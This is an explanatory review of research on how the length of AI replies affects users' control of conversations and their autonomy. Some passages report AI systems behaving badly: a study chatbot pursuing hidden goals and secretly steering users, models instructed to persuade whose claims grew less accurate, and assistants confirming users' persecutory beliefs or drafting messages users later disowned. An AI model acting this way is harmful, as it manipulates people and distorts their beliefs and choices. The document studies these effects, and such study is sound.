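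The normal share of control depends on the task. In *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, Walker and Whittaker (1990) applied the rules to 1,862 turns. Experts controlled 51% of turns when they helped callers with software and 60% on a radio phone-in about money. When they explained how to assemble a plastic water pump, they controlled 91%, both by phone and by keyboard. The person building the pump presumably wanted instructions, so a low share of control doesn't always mean that a user has lost something.

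The rules also allow for only one kind of lead. *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* separates leading the conversation from leading the task, because a speaker can take over one without the other. For example, the user briefly led the conversation by asking about old bottles, but the plan was still to buy a timer.

### Repairs and offers

The repair success rate is the fraction of user-initiated repairs that succeed. A repair succeeds if the assistant accepts the correction and its later replies are consistent with it. "They're in pots, not the ground" succeeds in the long version, but "I meant nearly nothing" fails in the short version, even though the assistant apologised. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes also recording how long a correction takes and whether it carries over to future behaviour.

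Large conversation logs give some idea of how often users recover from problems. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. About half contained friction, defined as anything that slows a user's progress. In about half of those, users responded with a direct repair, such as a correction or a missing piece of information, and 61.8% of these repairs led to a productive outcome, meaning clarification, refinement or learning. Asking for a simpler output led to a productive outcome in 80.3% of cases, although a simpler output is not necessarily a shorter one.

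A productive outcome differs slightly from a successful repair, because a conversation can recover in other ways. Both measures also leave out mistakes that nobody notices. A user who skims a long reply and misses three errors starts no repairs, and one who catches a single error and gets it fixed has a success rate of 100%. Researchers need to know how many mistakes there were, so they usually have to insert the mistakes themselves.

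For closing offers, the basic formula is offers accepted divided by offers made. The result depends on what counts as acceptance, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, found in a sample of WildChat conversations. They looked at 395 proposals in which the assistant suggested how it would proceed, a broader category than closing offers:

| User's response | Share of proposals |
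|---|---|
| Agreed explicitly | 7.3% |
| Agreed within limits | 2.0% |
| Went along without saying so | 41.3% |
| Changed the proposal | 21.5% |
| Rejected it | 3.5% |
| Neither acknowledged it nor built on it | 24.3% |

Uptake of proposals is about 9% if only explicit agreement counts, but 51% if going along with a proposal is enough. For example, a user who answers an offer to draft a letter with "Address it to the council" has gone along with the offer without saying yes.

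A high rate of accepted offers may mean that the assistant is pushy or that its offers are useful. The user in the short version accepted both offers, the second after failing to get anything better. Answering an assistant's question doesn't always hand over control either. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), a study of students working with an AI assistant, found that some students briefly answered the assistant's question and then immediately asked an unrelated one.

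### Asking the user

Researchers can find out how much control users felt they had by interviewing them, or by asking them to rate statements such as "I decided what we talked about" from 1 to 7 and averaging the ratings.

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, interviewed 22 adults who had spent a month chatting with Day, a companion chatbot the researchers had built. Day had hidden goals for each conversation. Some participants felt pushed when it kept asking about their feelings, and people saw it as taking over when it said it was bored and changed the subject. The researchers then revealed Day's strategies and the profiles it had built of its users. Some participants felt empowered, while others became disenchanted and felt that someone had been secretly steering them. People's sense of control can therefore change after a conversation, when they learn more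 about what the other party was doing.

Asking users whether they are satisfied is a poor substitute for asking how much control they have. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated conversations with Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average.

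### Can software do the counting?

Coding conversations by hand is slow, so studies of large logs rely on software. *An Analysis of Mixed Initiative and Collaboration in Information-Seeking Dialogues* (2020) used automatic measures to find patterns of initiative in more than 97,000 dialogues, and these patterns correlated with people's judgements of dialogue quality. This correlation makes the measures useful for assessing quality, but it doesn't establish that they measure control.

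Simple word lists can fail badly at this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, searched replies for three kinds of behaviour taken from conversation analysis. They used 18 words and phrases to detect hedging (softening a claim), 19 for repair and 26 for challenges to the previous turn. They then compared the results with a language model's judgements of the same replies, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa, or κ:

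κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose a word list and a judge each find repairs in 10 of 100 messages. If they chose their messages independently, we would expect them to agree on about 82 messages, one that both call a repair and 81 that neither does. Agreement of 82% would therefore give a κ of 0. If seven of the messages they picked were the same, they would agree on 94 of the 100, and κ would be (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67.

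The researchers made 30,000 comparisons for each of three sets of replies:

| Set of replies | Hedging | Repair | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models from different developers | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Versions of one Llama model | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Versions of one Qwen model | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Agreement on repair and challenge was barely better than chance in all three. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat their results for these two behaviours as exploratory and base their main claim on hedging. Even for hedging, a detector that worked well on one set worked poorly on another, so researchers need to recheck it on each new set.

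The tomato conversations suggest why repair is hard to detect. A search for "I meant" would find the correction in the short version but miss "They're in pots, not the ground", which is a repair only because of what the assistant had assumed. The replies in this study came from AI models posting to one another on a simulated forum, so detectors might perform differently on messages from real users. The model judge may also have made some mistakes, but κ is so low that at least one of the two methods isn't measuring repair.

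A language model can label conversations without relying on fixed phrases, but its labels also need checking. Before labelling their quarter of a million conversations, Shao and colleagues compared a model's labels with their own on ten conversations for each measure. At first, the model matched 56% of their labels. They revised its instructions until it matched all of them on those same conversations, which doesn't show how accurate it would be on new ones.

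This affects how much we can conclude from their main result on agency, in which the model placed 72% of conversations at a level where the human leads and the AI assists. But the scale concerns who is responsible for completing a task, and someone can be in charge of writing a report while the assistant keeps deciding what to discuss next.

### Benchmarks of support for user agency

Other researchers test the assistant's behaviour instead of coding whole conversations. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. They chose six behaviours that they think support agency. GPT-4.1 wrote and selected 500 user messages to test each behaviour. OpenAI's o3 then scored the replies of 25 models, starting from ten points and deducting some for each listed fault.

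| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects a user's unusual values, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
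| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or adviser | 33.0% |

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation. Twelve older models scored under 10% on asking clarifying questions, while four of the newest at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%.

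An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% on clarifying questions. Its score dropped when the researchers added a word limit to the prompt, but almost any other addition also lowered it, including a request to act as a helpful assistant. The drop therefore doesn't show that brevity discourages questions.

To check o3's scoring, the researchers had 468 people rate 900 of the replies and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to κ that works for numerical scores. Alpha was 0.58 between o3 and the average human score, but only 0.32 between one person and the average of the others. o3 was therefore closer to the average than a typical person was, but people agreed only weakly with each other, perhaps because they have different ideas about what supports agency. For example, some users might feel that an assistant overrides their wishes when it refuses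 to make a decision for them.

HumanAgencyBench tests replies to a single message, so it can't measure topics, repairs or whether offers are taken up. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a newer project that tests models over several turns. In *CentaurBench*, Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) compared how well models do a work task with how well they help someone else do it. The two rankings were only modestly correlated, and only one model's guidance was better, on average, than no guidance. A benchmark that rewards complete answers may therefore favour models that are not the best at helping people do their own work.

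Chen and colleagues built a benchmark that comes closer to measuring control over a conversation. It tests whether an assistant can distinguish proposals the user accepted from ones the user ignored. In one scenario, the assistant suggests declining all future sales pitches without asking the user first. In one version of the history, the user agrees. In the other, the user changes the subject without answering. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user agreed and ask the user otherwise. It gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly.

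Four small, inexpensive models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-Flash, got both right in at most 23% of such pairs with any of the memory systems tested. Two complete agent systems did no better. An inspection of their memories found that when they stored a proposal the user had ignored, they recorded it as a confirmed fact at least 86% of the time, which may partly explain their scores. Adding a separate record of what the user had accepted raised the scores of two models to between 36% and 56%.

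If a user ignores an assistant's offer, a study of a single chat would count it as a failed attempt at control. But an assistant with long-term memory may still act on the offer in a later chat, so researchers may have to follow users across several conversations.

### An experiment to isolate length

None of these studies separates the effect of length from the effects of content and endings. A suitable experiment could give people a real planning task, such as keeping their own plants alive during a holiday. Before the chat, each person would privately write down three things they wanted to find out. The assistant's first reply would contain the same facts in the same order for everyone, in one of four versions:

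| | Ends with a statement | Ends with a closing offer |
|---|---|---|
| About 80 words | A | B |
| About 320 words | C | D |

The longer versions would state the same facts in fuller sentences, and independent readers would check that the facts matched across both lengths. All four would make the same wrong assumption in the first sentence, for instance that the plants were in the ground, so that the researchers could see who corrected it.

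The main outcome would be the proportion of people, p, whose next message asked about something on their own list. Two coders would judge this from the list and the message, without seeing the reply, and report their agreement (κ). The next message gives the fairest comparison because the conversations will differ in content after that. Other outcomes would be whether people corrected the wrong assumption, whether they accepted the offer (in B and D), and how much control they said they had. Before collecting any data, the researchers would publish their choice of outcomes and the smallest difference they considered important.

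Three calculations would then separate the effects:

effect of length = [(p_C − p_A) + (p_D − p_B)] ÷ 2

effect of the offer = [(p_B − p_A) + (p_D − p_C)] ÷ 2

extra effect of an offer after a long reply = (p_D − p_C) − (p_B − p_A)

If 50% of the people who got short replies and 40% of those who got long replies pursued their own questions, the experiment would need about 780 people, 390 per reply length, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an extra effect of the same size in the third calculation would take about four times as many people, because that calculation compares two differences.

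Long replies from real assistants usually add information as well as words, so a fifth group could receive a 320-word reply that includes new subtopics and ends with a statement. Comparing this group with C would show the effect of the subtopics at the same length. If people in C pursued their own questions as often as those in A, but people in the fifth group did so less often, the subtopics rather than the length would be diverting them.

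## What long answers do to users' judgement and autonomy

Autonomy means acting on one's own reasons and aims, so it depends on what people think and do as a result of a conversation as well as on who directed it. Users can steer a whole conversation and still come away with a false belief, or let the assistant lead and end up better able to decide.

Autonomy is different from feeling in control or getting a good result. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to lend her brother £2,000. She wants to help him, but she cares more about staying on good terms. She may choose every topic in a chat with an assistant and feel fully in control, yet refuse the loan because the assistant wrongly told her that lending money to relatives is illegal. If she instead lends the money knowing that she may never get it back, she has acted on her own reasons even if her brother doesn't repay her.

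Users distinguish a good result from a sense of control. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found that chatbot users' satisfaction exceeded their feeling of control by 0.72 standard deviations, a medium-to-large gap. The paper suggests that users can check and correct a chatbot, but that their corrections don't have predictable, lasting effects.

Making the final choice doesn't guarantee autonomy either. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that people who choose to use something an AI has written don't necessarily control the action it carries out. The woman might send the assistant's draft message to her brother without noticing that it sounds colder than she intended.

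Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations offers a more precise test, under which an interaction disempowers someone to the extent that it leads them to inaccurate beliefs, to value judgements that aren't truly their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Deferring to an adviser isn't disempowering by itself, and neither is losing a skill, as when people who rely on GPS forget how to navigate by the stars.

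Experiments rarely measure autonomy directly. They measure things that affect it, such as confidence in an answer, political opinions or personal priorities. Some experiments change how much the AI writes, some change whether the user can reply, and others study an AI that has been told to lead.

### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people trust an answer more when its explanation is longer. They showed 179 people 40 questions each, along with an AI model's answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions were multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and others were trivia.

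The models wrote explanations of three lengths. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest kind, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence in it.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. The Bayes factor for the difference between long and short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times more likely if length affected confidence than if it didn't. This is strong evidence that length affected confidence, but it doesn't measure by how much.

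The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a participant rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.50. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A person who trusts an answer because it is long would probably reject that reason if they noticed it. But the long explanations in the experiment also contained more reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more reasons from the effect of more words.

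The participants also had little chance of checking the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An expert might have done better, for instance by noticing that one short explanation gave the right answer to a physics question but falsely claimed that velocity is conserved in collisions. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old, but this matters less in a study of how people read.

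Other features of an explanation may matter less than its length. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation and found no evidence that the kind substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people trusted an answer much less when the model wrote that it was not sure. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Shortening replies could therefore do harm if it removes statements of doubt, as Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty seems to have done.

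### More claims, more persuasion

Long replies can also change people's opinions, because they have room for more claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models. In most conversations, the model had instructions to persuade the participant. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

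The researchers gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or providing facts and evidence. Telling the models to provide information worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Strategies that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

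This association doesn't prove that the number of claims was the cause, because a model that tells stories differs in many ways from one that lists facts. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing length. It compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply on average and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and began replying in under a second.

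In a follow-up, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI and a chance to see what it would have written in their place. Their messages became 19% longer and contained about 54% more checkable claims, but they were not clearly more persuasive. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The researchers also tested an AI limited to human speed and length, whose replies averaged about 51 words and took about 92 seconds. This AI had no advantage over the coached debaters and was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, even though its conversations had almost as many turns (6.4 compared with 6.5).

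This is the best evidence that long replies give an AI more influence, but the restriction changed speed as well as length. People may have lost interest while waiting a minute and a half for each reply. The restricted AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points relative to a chat about a neutral topic. By these figures, it kept roughly 70% of the unrestricted AI's effect with replies of about 50 words.

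Changing someone's mind doesn't necessarily reduce their autonomy. A voter who changes their opinion after learning a relevant fact has a better reason for the new opinion than they had for the old one. But the claims that persuade them may be false. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A participant given 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation could hardly have checked them all.

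These models had instructions to persuade, unlike an assistant answering an ordinary question. The results show what long replies can do when someone uses them to push a particular view, but they don't measure how often assistants push a view unprompted.

### Chatting compared with reading

In the 2025 study, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and those with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive. Conversation may influence people more than the same material on a page, but this comparison can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of length, because the conversations averaged seven turns and probably contained much more text than the message.

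In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) compared chatting with reading when the AI had no position to defend. They recruited 200 adults in the United States and assigned 50 to each of four conditions: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a fixed AI-written text. Each participant advised people facing three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay.

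Participants wrote their first and third pieces of advice without AI. For the second, they either chatted with a model for up to ten minutes or read a text of about 350 words. The models had instructions to help participants think, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them".

After each task, participants rated how much they resembled people described in 19 short portraits, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers grouped the ratings into four kinds of value: openness to change (O), self-enhancement (E), which includes achievement and power, conservation (C), which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence (T), which includes care for others. They subtracted each person's average rating, so that the scores reflected priorities, and then calculated:

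personal focus = (4O + 3E) ÷ 7 − (5C + 5T) ÷ 10

A positive score means that someone gives more weight to personal interests than to their relations with others.

Personal focus rose 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more after the chats than after reading. Most of the change came from self-enhancement, and participants did not report caring much less about other people. The difference had almost vanished by the end of the third task, which took about six minutes.

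An AI can therefore shift people's priorities without recommending anything. In this case the shift was brief, but it could still matter to someone who makes a decision during the chat. The woman with the brother, for example, might send her refusal before her priorities return to normal.

Rahman and colleagues found no sign that longer replies caused the shift. The median first reply was 191 words long for Claude, 151 for ChatGPT and 87 for Gemini, but the three groups of users shifted by similar amounts.

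However, the study could have missed a substantial effect of length, because it could reliably detect only changes of about 0.1 points or more per 100 words. At that rate, an extra 400 words would change someone's score by about 0.4 points, as much as the entire shift.

The study also cannot show that interaction alone was responsible. The chats took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading, and the models could raise new considerations, while the fixed text only restated those already in the dilemma. Some participants may have thought about the problem for longer and concluded that the person asking for advice should put themselves first.

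### Steering with short messages

Day, the companion chatbot with hidden conversational goals, shows that an AI can steer people with short messages. Yun and colleagues instructed it to write at most three sentences at a time. Some of the replies they published run to about five sentences, still far shorter than a typical assistant's answer.

The 22 participants chatted with Day for roughly 75 hours in total, over about 192 sessions. In some weeks, Day kept exploring one subject in depth, and in others it changed the subject often. Half of the participants said it sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. One woman felt that its constant questions left her no "time and space to organize the flow". She also asked it to say "partner", but it kept saying "boyfriend" because "partner" sounded too formal.

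Twelve participants also acted on Day's suggestions outside the chat. One visited a bookshop with his girlfriend, and others stopped to meditate. This doesn't mean they lost autonomy, since someone can take up a suggestion because it appeals to them.

Some participants also resisted. One began asking Day the questions, and another answered its questions with her own. Four participants liked its initiative. One woman said that ChatGPT agreed with her when she complained, which made her spiral, whereas Day helped by asking about something else, which changed her train of thought. Another user might have resented the interruption.

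The researchers recruited the participants, mostly in their twenties, through personal contacts. Day also posed as a human friend, which ordinary assistants don't do. The study didn't test longer messages, so it can't show whether length would have made the steering stronger or easier to ignore.

### When users hand over their judgement

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The most common severe risk was distortion of the user's beliefs, which appeared in only 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300).

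The risk was highest in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software development.

Actual harm was harder to detect. There were signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had taken actions they regretted or that weren't true to them in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice don't always return to the same chat to say so.

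In the most worrying conversations, the assistant usually gave users what they had asked for. Some wanted it to confirm that others were persecuting them, and it did. Others asked what to say to a romantic partner and received complete messages, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. A few later wrote things like "it wasn't me", meaning the message they had sent didn't sound like them.

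Users' ratings are an especially poor guide when a user has come to believe something false. Conversations with signs of such beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those with signs of distorted actions received a lower share, perhaps because users had noticed the problem.

The study didn't measure the length of replies, and many of its examples don't depend on length. An assistant can support a delusion with the single word "CONFIRMED", and a message to a partner may be only two lines long. Long conversations may matter more than long replies, since many of the severe cases continued for dozens of exchanges. But people in distress may talk for longer, so the length may be a result of the problem.

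### Does a full answer give users more choice?

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that chatbots give users an illusion of agency. Users appear to have much control because they can type anything, ask for another reply and choose what to do next, but a chatbot usually gives one answer that looks complete. A search engine shows users a list of sources that may disagree, whereas a chatbot selects facts and viewpoints for them, and they can't easily see what it left out.

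Ghosh and colleagues also object that chatbots often end replies by offering several next steps but rarely invite users to dispute what they have just read. The woman might have to choose between a draft loan agreement and a repayment schedule when she doubts whether the assistant was right to recommend a loan at all.

This is an argument about the design of chatbots, and the paper doesn't test it experimentally. It also applies to short answers, since one like "Lend it, but put it in writing" leaves out more alternatives than a page of advice does. A long answer may look more complete, but it has room for opposing views and for the reasons behind a recommendation, which give the user something to dispute.

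A full answer can support autonomy by showing people options they didn't know they had. The assistant might tell the woman that she could lend a smaller amount, give her brother some money without expecting it back, or pay one of his bills directly. If the last option hadn't occurred to her, a short reply would leave her to discover it through further questions, and people who know little about a subject often don't know what to ask.

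Long, balanced texts don't necessarily push people in one direction. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who read 350 words of considerations changed their priorities only about a third as much as those who chatted. But the text added no options, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a longer list of choices.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that people who use chatbots daily often feel more capable as a result, and that this feeling is an important reason they continue. The paper distinguishes this feeling from real changes in what people can do. It covers chatbot use in general, so it can't show that longer replies cause the feeling.

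If a user asked for a long answer, cutting it short would also override their decision, though many users get long answers by default.

### Which users benefit

The case for long answers is strongest when users are new to a subject but can judge the options for themselves. A woman doesn't need expertise to know whether she would rather pay her brother's car repair bill than give him cash. Someone who wants to keep tomato plants watered during a holiday can test an upturned bottle for a day before leaving.

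Long answers are riskier for novices who can't check what they read. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study lacked the knowledge to check the answers, and the added text made them more confident but no better at spotting errors. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew relatively little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). Novices may also have the most to gain from a full explanation if it is accurate.

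Experts can check more of a long answer than other users can, but they are less likely to need one. A tax adviser who asks for the current rate of a tax already knows which exceptions matter. Extra paragraphs will mostly waste her time, although one might remind her of a recent change in the law.

For people making personal decisions, the kind of help matters more than the length. If a woman is deciding how to help her brother, a long reply that sets out several options leaves her to decide what she owes him. But the assistant may replace her judgement with its own if it builds a long case against him based only on her account of an argument, or if it simply replies, "He is using you."
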